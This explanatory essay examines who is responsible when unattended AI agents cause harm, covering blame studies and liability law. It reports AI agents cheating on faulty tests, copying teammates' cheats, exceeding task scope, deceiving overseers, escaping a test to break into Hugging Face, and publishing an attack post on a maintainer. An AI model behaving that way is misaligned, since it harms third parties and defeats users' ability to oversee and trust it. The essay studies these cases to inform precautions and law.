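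Suppose 50 such agents work one after another. If none of them can see the others' work, we should expect 3.5 of them to cheat (50 × 7%). If each can see all the earlier work, and the system accepts every cheat, we should expect about 35. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 97% either way, because the first to cheat has no earlier cheating to copy. Contagion therefore affects the amount of damage a user should expect more than the chance of any damage.

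Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

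A user who runs a single agent may face this problem too. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. An agent that keeps records of its work might therefore repeat a cheat it finds there. Handing the work to a new agent seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation in 70% of cases. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% for agents whose first problem came with no record of teammates' work.

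An agent's behavior also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to an agent that answers email.

Users may encourage an agent to cheat without meaning to. Telling agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 to 30 out of 68. A user could write such a sentence just to explain how the work gets checked. Few would guess that it makes cheating several times more likely, so it would be harsh to call a user careless for including it.

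### What a user can know beforehand

By the end of 2026, someone about to leave an agent unattended can know that agents sometimes ignore instructions, obey strangers, go beyond their task and report work they haven't done. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Users can therefore know which types of harm may occur, and these types are narrow enough to suggest precautions. MJ Rathbun's user had less information in early 2026, though the Replit case was already public.

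Nobody can know in advance which run will go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But even specialists testing the model couldn't have picked out those nine runs beforehand, and an ordinary user is no better able to predict what an agent will do in a given run.

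Users also can't work out from experience how likely a rare harm is. In the earlier example, the accountant was negligent to skip the morning check if the chance of a leak was above 1 in 3,600 per night. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than this, the accountant would need about 10,800 nights without a leak, because

(1 − 1/3,600)¹⁰'⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 250 nights a year, that takes 43 years, so the accountant has good reason to choose precautions that work whatever the exact rate is.

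### Controls that work while the user is away

Instructions are the least dependable of these. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest wording, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more when told not to. Changing the instructions still made up 36% of the lasting remedies proposed in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, more than any other.

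Narrow permissions work whether or not the model follows instructions. An agent that can't reach a database can't delete it. But the limits have to cover every route to the harm. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, but it could use the command line freely, so it was able to remove its entire email setup. It would have been safer to give Ash a way to delete single emails and no access to the command line.

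If a task requires dangerous access, the user can have the software hold actions that are hard to undo, like the accountant's attachments, until the user confirms them. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and they should defer to their owner, so the software has to enforce the hold. As Ash's case shows, the confirmation request also has to go to the user, not to whoever is writing to the agent. If only a few kinds of action need confirmation, the user is more likely to read each request, and the agent can do everything else overnight.

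Logs can help users detect harm, though they can't prevent the first instance of it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived people. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging, but an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear in the collection.

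These controls work best against single, plainly harmful acts and much less well against a pattern of acts that each look harmless, such as the secretary agent's refusals to meet students.

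## How people assign blame and behave when they delegate to AI

Most people who hear that an agent harmed someone will judge its user without reading the agent's logs. Some of them may sit on a jury or employ the user, so how they judge matters even if they are wrong.

Carro and Lagnado, who distinguished the three degrees of autonomy, ran five online studies of such judgments in the UK and the US. Each participant read a version of the same story about an AI, a man named Henry Brown, and a hack of hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, which lost millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants didn't have to divide a fixed amount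 of blame.

### An order, a vague goal and no goal at all

The 50 participants in Study 1 read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45.0. They also thought the AI was better able than Brown to foresee the outcome (67.9 versus 38.1). In explaining their ratings, they mentioned intent or foreseeability in 26% of their answers and autonomy in 20%.

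In Study 2, about 160 people each read one of three versions.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose the goal as well as the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The drop in blame for Brown from 86.7 to 49.7 could be due to the AI's greater autonomy or to his different intention, because both change at the same step. In the first version he wants a crime committed, and the story calls him "a malicious user", while in the second he has an innocent goal.

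Comparing the second and third versions is a better test of autonomy, and blame for Brown hardly falls between them. But this comparison still doesn't isolate autonomy, because Brown also does less in the third version. He gives no instruction and only tells the AI that he needs funds for a political campaign. A cleaner test would keep his intention fixed, for instance by comparing a Brown who orders a particular hack with one who tells the AI to steal the money however it likes.

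It is also odd that Brown, who merely talks about his political plans, received an average blame rating of 49.4. The standard deviation of these ratings was 35 points, compared with about 29 for numbers picked at random between 0 and 100, so many participants must have blamed him heavily while many others hardly blamed him.

In Study 3, which had another 160 participants, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him only to generate money and he chose to hack, participants rated his blame at 93.9, compared with 73.7 for the AI that made the same choice in Study 2. They rated the AI's blame for giving the vague instruction at 25.9, about half of Brown's rating when he gave it. When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants blamed Brown more than the AI in either role.

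People therefore seem to blame a human more than an AI for playing the same part. However, none of the studies includes a version in which one person tells another to make money, so we can't tell whether people blame the user of an AI agent that commits a crime more or less than they would blame someone who hired a bookkeeper who turned out to be a thief.

### Adding a developer, or splitting the AI in two

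Study 4, with about 160 participants, is the closest to the case of an unattended agent. It added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, Brown asks the AI for money and then goes grocery shopping, leaving it unsupervised. Experts say the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper security tests, which it failed to do. The developer says it expects users to supervise the AI continuously. In the other version, Brown orders the hack, and the developer released the AI despite knowing from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks.

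| Version of Study 4 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hack | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Brown asked only for money and went shopping | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Brown got less blame for going shopping (36.4) than he had in Study 2 for asking for money (49.7). This doesn't show that people think better of users who leave, because Carro and Lagnado added the shopping trip and the careless developer in the same version. The trip may have raised blame for Brown while the developer lowered it by more.

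It is sensible to blame Brown less once we know about the developer, because a user may assume that a company has tested a product it offers to the public. If it hasn't, the user has a better excuse. A user who orders a crime can't use this excuse, and adding the developer did not lower the blame for the version of Brown who ordered one.

The result of Study 5 is harder to justify. Another 160 people read a story that describes the AI as two components, a language model that plans the hack and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated his blame at 28.2, down from 49.7 in Study 2, and rated the model's at 69.9 and the tool's at 79.3. But most AI agents consist of a model and the software around it, so the story describes the same kind of machine in more detail, and Brown behaves no better. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread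 responsibility over more components, leaving less for Brown, although the separate rating scales allowed them to blame the components without blaming him less.

The true effect may be smaller than 21 points because the stories in Study 2 mention Brown's political campaign and those in Studies 4 and 5 don't, and the later participants were about eight years older on average. Study 1 also left out the campaign, and Brown's blame rating there was 45.0. Compared with that figure, splitting the AI into components lowered blame for him by about 17 points and adding the developer lowered it by about 9. But if blame depends even partly on how many components a story names, a company's press office could protect the company or a careless user by describing the software in detail.

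### The nearest human

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A user who gets less blame than the AI and its developer is in the opposite position. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blaming someone with so little control protects the technology's reputation, and often the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to conclude that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

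Elish sees the same pattern in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Days after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the test driver. The driver may have been streaming a television programme, so some of this blame may have been justified.

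Some automated systems have no crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time of that coverage, nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish thinks crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

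This may explain why Brown received relatively little blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants learned at once that the AI had chosen the crime and that the developer had skipped its tests. Someone reading the news about a real agent may know only who ran it. Brown was also out buying groceries, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had visibly done something wrong during the accident.

People may also blame whoever is left once they can't blame the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping or a leaked manuscript. After some training in what counts as legal fault, they assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% of them gave the AI a share. They then learned that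 an AI can't legally be at fault and had to divide the fault again.

After the jurors learned about the law, the company took on only part of the AI's share of the blame. In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. In the kidnapping case, the victims had posted videos that made it possible to clone a voice, and had not checked whether the kidnapping was real. The percentages had to add up to 100, so any blame taken off the AI had to be assigned to others. It is still worrying that some of it went to the victims, because their conduct had not changed. Shambaugh had a similar experience when some online commenters took the agent's side.

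Whether the user of an unattended agent is in a crumple zone depends on how much control they had. The operators at Three Mile Island had to work with a control room that other people had designed. MJ Rathbun's user chose the agent's tools and many of its instructions, and chose not to review its posts. Blaming the user for these choices isn't the kind of mistake Elish describes, though blaming them for malice might be.

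### Cheating through a machine

A user who gives a vague goal isn't always innocent. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

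In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some told the program what to report for each possible roll. Others chose whether it would learn from example reports that were honest, partly inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants made their report | Share who were honest |
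|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example reports | About 50% |
| Set the dial | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results among those who did.

These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, which don't depend on how many positions count as honest.

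The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the program to report a one as a six, while a participant using the dial can ask for profit without spelling out the false report.

Users of AI agents usually give instructions in ordinary language, which can be as precise as a rule or as vague as the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, similar to the result with rules and far below the result with the dial. There was no clear evidence that they asked an AI to cheat more than they asked a person. In a second task, participants had to report their earnings and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted AI agents to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

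Human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. People followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. But they illustrate what a user gives up by delegating to a machine, since a human assistant may well refuse to cheat.

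Together with Carro and Lagnado's results, this suggests a problem, because people blame a user much less for asking an AI to make money than for ordering a crime, and some users would rather ask for profit than for cheating. Suppose the freelance accountant tells an agent to get some overdue invoices paid and adds, "I don't need the details." If the accountant suspects that the agent will threaten the customers, they have foreseen the type of harm and are to blame for risking it. But an accountant who simply trusts the agent might write exactly the same words, and the logs wouldn't show whether the accountant suspected anything.

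This gives us little reason to suspect MJ Rathbun's user. The participants earned more if the program cheated, but it is hard to see what the user gained from an attack on a volunteer maintainer.

### When the agent's actions feel like one's own

Köbis and colleagues argue that delegating makes cheating easier because it puts some distance between the user and the act. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* argues that a highly personalised agent could create a moral risk in the opposite way, by strengthening the user's sense that they are the author of its actions. The paper is an anonymous theoretical draft, and nobody has yet tested its predictions.

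The draft's example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades look like ones she would have made, so she approves its strategies and never overrides it. Under competitive pressure, the agent starts exploiting less informed traders in thinly traded securities. She may be able to see these trades, but they feel like her own clever strategy, so she doesn't think to ask whether they are wrong.

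This argument has two steps. First, people feel they are the author of an action when it fits easily with what they intended, even if they didn't carry it out. The draft relies on experiments in which people felt more in control of an action if an earlier cue had matched it. But those people performed simple actions themselves, which is very different from having an agent trade shares. Second, we rarely examine our own routine actions morally unless something seems wrong. A driver, for example, doesn't reflect on the ethics of every lane change.

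If this is right, a user with a personalised agent should feel more like the author of its actions than a user with a generic agent doing the same task, and should be slower to step in when it becomes aggressive. The draft proposes to test this with a game in which players compete for a shared resource. If players stepped in just as quickly with personalised agents as with generic ones, that would be evidence against the theory.

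The draft's own theory predicts a weaker effect for unattended agents. The user's sense of authorship should be strongest when the agent suggests or drafts an action and the user can still veto it. It should fade, or at best level off, when the agent acts alone and the user only sees the results later. So the investor who watches her dashboard is a better example of the effect than a user who is asleep.

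A stronger sense of authorship doesn't reduce the user's responsibility, and the draft doesn't claim otherwise. The investor can still check what her agent is doing to other traders. Feeling like the author doesn't make her responsible either, since she might feel the same about a trade that nobody could have predicted. Her responsibility depends on whether she could have known about the harm and prevented it. Feeling like the author may make her less likely to check.

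### From blame to responsibility

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime. But a gap theorist can accept all of these ratings, because people may blame someone who doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility. Danaher's retribution gap even depends on people looking for a culprit when nobody deserves punishment.

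The ratings also don't support blaming only the user. When Brown asked only for money, participants blamed the AI more than him in every study that tested this. If their judgment proves that Brown is responsible, it also proves that the AI is. Perhaps some participants used "blame" to mean only that the AI caused the losses or malfunctioned. It may be relevant that after Nguyen and colleagues trained people in legal fault, most gave the AI no share at all, though the accidents they judged were also quite different from a bank robbery.

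The studies don't include the case that would matter most for the gap argument, in which everyone took due care. The developer is at fault in both versions of Study 4, and the other studies leave the developer out. A better story would have a careful user and a developer who tested the AI thoroughly. If people still blamed the user as much as they blamed Brown, this would suggest they blame users just for starting the agent.

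By definition, a responsibility gap requires that it *seems* someone should be responsible, and surveys can test whether it seems so to most people. The high ratings for the AI suggest that participants saw the hack as a wrong and not just an accident. Surveys can also test whether other people share a philosopher's intuitions. Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer who deployed an autonomous weapon. If ordinary people disagree about such cases as widely as they did about Brown, that intuition needs an argument to support it.

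The foreseeability ratings bear more directly on whether a user was negligent, because what a reasonable person would have foreseen depends partly on what ordinary people know. Participants rated foreseeability for Brown at 42.4 in Study 2 when he asked only for money, and at 25.1 in Study 4. But they were rating whether he could foresee this particular outcome, and he might have expected an agent to do something illegal for money without thinking of a bank. Participants also knew the outcome, which tends to make it look more predictable than it was.

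Philosophers who start from our practices give more weight to judgments of blame, but even for them, a reaction that people would give up on reflection is unlikely to be fitting. Showing the same people both descriptions of the AI would test whether the result of Study 5 is such a reaction. If they blamed Brown equally in both, the 28.2 would look like a product of the wording.

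## How the law assigns harm when the user was not in control

Jurors may blame a user less because the account of what happened names more pieces of software, but they still have to apply a rule about who pays. Such a rule can sometimes get victims compensated even when no one seems responsible for the harm.

### Fault, vicarious and strict liability

Under *fault liability*, people pay only if they meant to do the harm or were negligent. Under *vicarious liability*, people pay for wrongs that others commit while working for them, even if they chose and supervised those workers well. Under *strict liability*, people pay even if they took care. The analysis *AB 316* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists certain products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities as areas where strict liability applies.

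The choice between these rules matters even when everyone is careful. In the example of the 10,000 careful accountants, their agents' leaks cost clients $5 million a year. Under fault liability, the clients bear the whole loss. If users are strictly liable, the accountants pay an average of $500 a year each. If the developer is strictly liable instead, it will probably add about $500 to its yearly price, so the accountants pay about the same. But the developer, unlike the accountants, can retrain the model, so making the developer liable is more likely to reduce next year's leaks.

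### The Matplotlib post under each rule

If Shambaugh sued over the post that MJ Rathbun published about him, he would need to know who the user is, because none of these rules helps if the defendant can't be found.

The most damaging claim would be that the user ordered or approved the post. Claimants in civil cases normally have to show that their version is more likely than not. Shambaugh himself puts the chance that this claim is true at 20%, or 25% if the human who may have been posing as an AI was the user. He would therefore lose on this claim unless the transcripts supported it.

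He would also have to show that the post was defamatory. American law requires a false statement of fact. Calling a maintainer insecure may be opinion, so the details the agent invented are a better basis for a claim. A private person has to show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, and a public figure has to show that the defendant knew it was false or seriously doubted it. A volunteer maintainer of a widely used library may or may not count as a public figure in a dispute about that library. If he does, leaving the agent unattended helps the user a great deal, because a user who never read the post had no beliefs about whether it was true.

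If negligence is enough, Shambaugh could argue that a careful user would have read the agent's posts before they were published. The user would reply that nobody could have foreseen this attack. The court would then have to decide how broadly to describe what the user should have foreseen, a question philosophers also disagree about.

Vicarious liability would suit Shambaugh best if it applied. The user had given the agent the job of blogging about its work, which is what the post was about. If a human employee had written it, the employer might well have to pay without being at fault. But an employer pays for a wrong that the employee committed, and an AI agent can't legally commit one because, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out, most jurisdictions require legal personality for liability. To apply the doctrine, a court would have to treat the agent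 as if it were an employee.

A claim against the model's developer would be harder to prove, because Shambaugh would have to separate the effect of the model's training from that of the line "Don't stand down" without access to the training records or the user's logs.

| Kind of liability | What he would have to prove against the user | What he would have to prove against the developer |
|---|---|---|
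| Fault: intent | The user ordered or approved the post | The developer meant the model to make such attacks, which nobody suggests |
| Fault: negligence | A reasonable user would have foreseen this kind of post and prevented it | A reasonable developer would have found and reduced the model's tendency to attack people, and this would have prevented the post |
| Vicarious | The law treats the agent as an employee, and the post was part of its job | The agent was working for the developer and not just running on its model |
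| Strict | A rule makes people pay for what their agents do, and this agent harmed him | The model was defective, the defect led to the post, and the law compensates this kind of harm |

### The defence that California ruled out

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI, whether a hobbyist or a company, may not answer such a claim by arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Civil Code to address Artificial Intelligence defences in civil actions*, it took effect on January 1, 2026.

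The law does less than this may suggest. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and that it knows of no defendant who has won with the forbidden argument. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would create strict liability by excluding evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted text expressly allows both, along with evidence about causation.

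A defendant can therefore still use much of Matthias's argument. A user in California can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what it did, which was always the more important claim. The Assembly committee quotes an earlier analysis according to which the bill was meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. The final wording is hard to reconcile with that aim.

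Courts will have to decide which testimony falls under the ban on arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. Suppose MJ Rathbun's user testifies that the agent added "Don't stand down" to its own instructions. The user may not offer this testimony to make the banned argument, but it seems to be admissible as evidence about foreseeability if the point is that the user had no way of knowing about the line.

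Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) cites AB 316 as one sign that the US generally holds the people and companies behind an agent accountable. That seems right about where the law is heading. But a user who took every reasonable precaution can still win under AB 316, and the victim may then receive nothing.

### A chatbot and a search engine

Both Californian committees cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the website, the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction,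 but Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Many accounts of the case report that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but that was Rivers's description of its argument. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

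The legal basis for this was fault, although it sounds like strict liability. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 including interest and fees.

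The tribunal member did not identify any test or safeguard that a careful airline would have used. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so he had little to examine. Fault liability can therefore work much like strict liability for a defendant that brings no evidence of its precautions. MJ Rathbun's user could at least present some evidence, such as the sealed-off virtual machine, though it protected the user rather than the people the agent might harm.

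The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada gives Shambaugh only limited help. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling Moffatt a service, and Moffatt lost money by believing what the chatbot wrote. Shambaugh was not the user's customer, and he complains that other people might believe the post, though he didn't believe it himself.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court in June 2026 held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Google couldn't avoid liability by saying that users can check the facts themselves, because the court regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. Schneier contrasts a phone company, which carries whatever its customers say and isn't liable for it, with a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them.

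A user who leaves an agent to run a blog doesn't fit either description well. The user didn't choose the words, but wasn't just passing on those of another speaker whom the victim could sue. If the law treats the user as a carrier, nobody is liable as the publisher of the post, which is a good reason to treat the user more like a newspaper that prints articles without reading them. But a court might be more reluctant to impose the same duty on a hobbyist than on Google, which runs its summaries for profit and can afford lawyers and insurance.

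### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if no one proves the manufacturer was at fault, and its definition of a product includes software. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026.

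The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the old directive continued to apply to those placed on the market before that day. Neither covered a product first sold on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on May 7, 2026, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The software that attacked Shambaugh in February 2026 was already on the market, so the new rules wouldn't apply to it under either wording.

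Under the directive, a machine's unpredictability does not excuse the maker of a later product. According to one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's view. The European Union's reason is that people may legitimately expect software to be designed so that it doesn't behave dangerously.

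Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One attack in a million runs may not make a model defective. But the directive makes proof easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

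Manufacturers can still use something like Matthias's argument as a defence. They escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. The defence will become harder to use as researchers publish more about how agents fail. Member states may also abolish it for certain categories of product.

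The manufacturer also remains liable to the victim for all of the damage when a defect and a third person's act, such as a user's carelessness, cause it together. This fits Zimmerman's view that one person's responsibility isn't reduced because another is responsible too. By contrast, California's AB 316 still lets the developer present evidence of the user's fault.

The directive's main limitation is that it covers only certain kinds of harm: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so Shambaugh could claim only if the attack had caused him a medically recognised illness. The accountants' leaks aren't covered either, because a breach of privacy doesn't by itself trigger liability. Nor is the deletion of a company's database.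 Most of the harms in this debate's examples therefore fall outside the directive, although victims may have claims under national law or data protection law.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenClaw qualifies, its programmers aren't liable under the directive, but a company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. Ordinary users aren't liable either. Someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, but only if they then supply it or use it commercially, and as far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun's user did neither.

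A second law was supposed to help with claims that depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission's proposal of September 28, 2022 would have let courts presume a causal link unless the defendant showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. A hobbyist's coding agent might not have counted as high-risk, and the victim would still have needed to show fault.

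In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission approved the withdrawal on July 16, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official on October 6. Claims against users therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

### A law that frees the person in the car

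The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest example of a law that takes responsibility away from a person who has handed over control. It defines a *user-in-charge* as someone in an authorised self-driving vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light.

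The vehicle may issue a *transition demand*, which requires the person to take over within a set time. The immunity normally ends when that time is up. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the person walks away from the vehicle. A person also loses it by tampering with the equipment so that the feature runs where it isn't authorised to. The immunity covers only the way the vehicle is driven, so a person can still be guilty of an offence for not being qualified to drive.

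Part 1 of the UK Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically a company. This entity has "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It must have a good reputation and sound finances, and its name goes in a public register. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

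However, the company's "general responsibility" for safety doesn't make it guilty of running the red light, and the user-in-charge isn't guilty either. The company has a duty to prevent such incidents and faces consequences if it fails. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the Act leaves a culpability gap for the individual offence but is designed to close the active responsibility gap. Separately, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the vehicle's insurer to compensate people injured while the vehicle is driving itself. That Act is already in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026).

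A similar immunity for users of AI agents would be hard to justify at present. The person in the car is allowed to stop watching because the government has judged the car safe enough for the roads it is authorised for. The general aim is for such cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The car must also give the person enough time to take over, and cope safely if they don't. MJ Rathbun's user had no such assurance. An agent built to this standard would stop safely if it asked for approval and got no reply.

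A user-in-charge has to be able to take control, so a sleeping user doesn't really qualify. Someone who leaves an agent running is more like the passenger in a vehicle without anyone in charge. On such journeys the user may stop watching, but someone else must watch instead, and the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. Nobody had taken on that role for MJ Rathbun.

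Much of this is still a plan. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, the part of the Act on permits for passenger services came into force on May 15, 2026. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for the full scheme.

### When several companies are involved, or only one

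The Act works because the government can identify one company for each vehicle, which is harder to do with agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine what happens when regulated firms, such as banks, let agents act for them. As with the insurance company's leak, each party has only part of the knowledge needed to prevent a harm, and some risks may be unknown to everyone until the agent is running.

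Reed and colleagues consider whether a firm could be responsible simply because it chose the agent to do the work, as it might choose a human representative or a machine. They reply that the law doesn't hold people responsible for everything their representatives or machines do. Responsibility also depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took, so the comparison raises the same problem it was meant to solve. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also hold developers and others responsible according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

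The rule for contracts is simpler. Reed and colleagues note that a United Nations model law makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If an agent orders 500 printers overnight, its user must normally pay for them unless the seller could see that the order was absurd. Unlike Shambaugh, the seller has a chance to notice the mistake.

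Dividing liability by contribution requires evidence of who contributed what. Srinivasan (2026) argues that when agents pass work to other agents, a claimant can hardly prove which one caused the harm without a record of the instructions and data exchanged at each step. Most such systems don't keep one, so the claimant may lose even if somebody was plainly at fault.

The law can be uncertain even when a single company both built and started the agent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that they were trying to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's, according to SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026). Models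 from Anthropic also entered other companies' systems that year. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds that the law does not clearly settle who is liable.

A negligence claim seems fairly promising in such a case. The company knew it was testing what its agents could do to computer systems, so an escape was the kind of harm it should have guarded against. And since the company was developer, deployer and user at once, it couldn't shift the blame to another party in one of those roles. Criminal liability is more doubtful, because nobody at the company seems to have intended a break-in.

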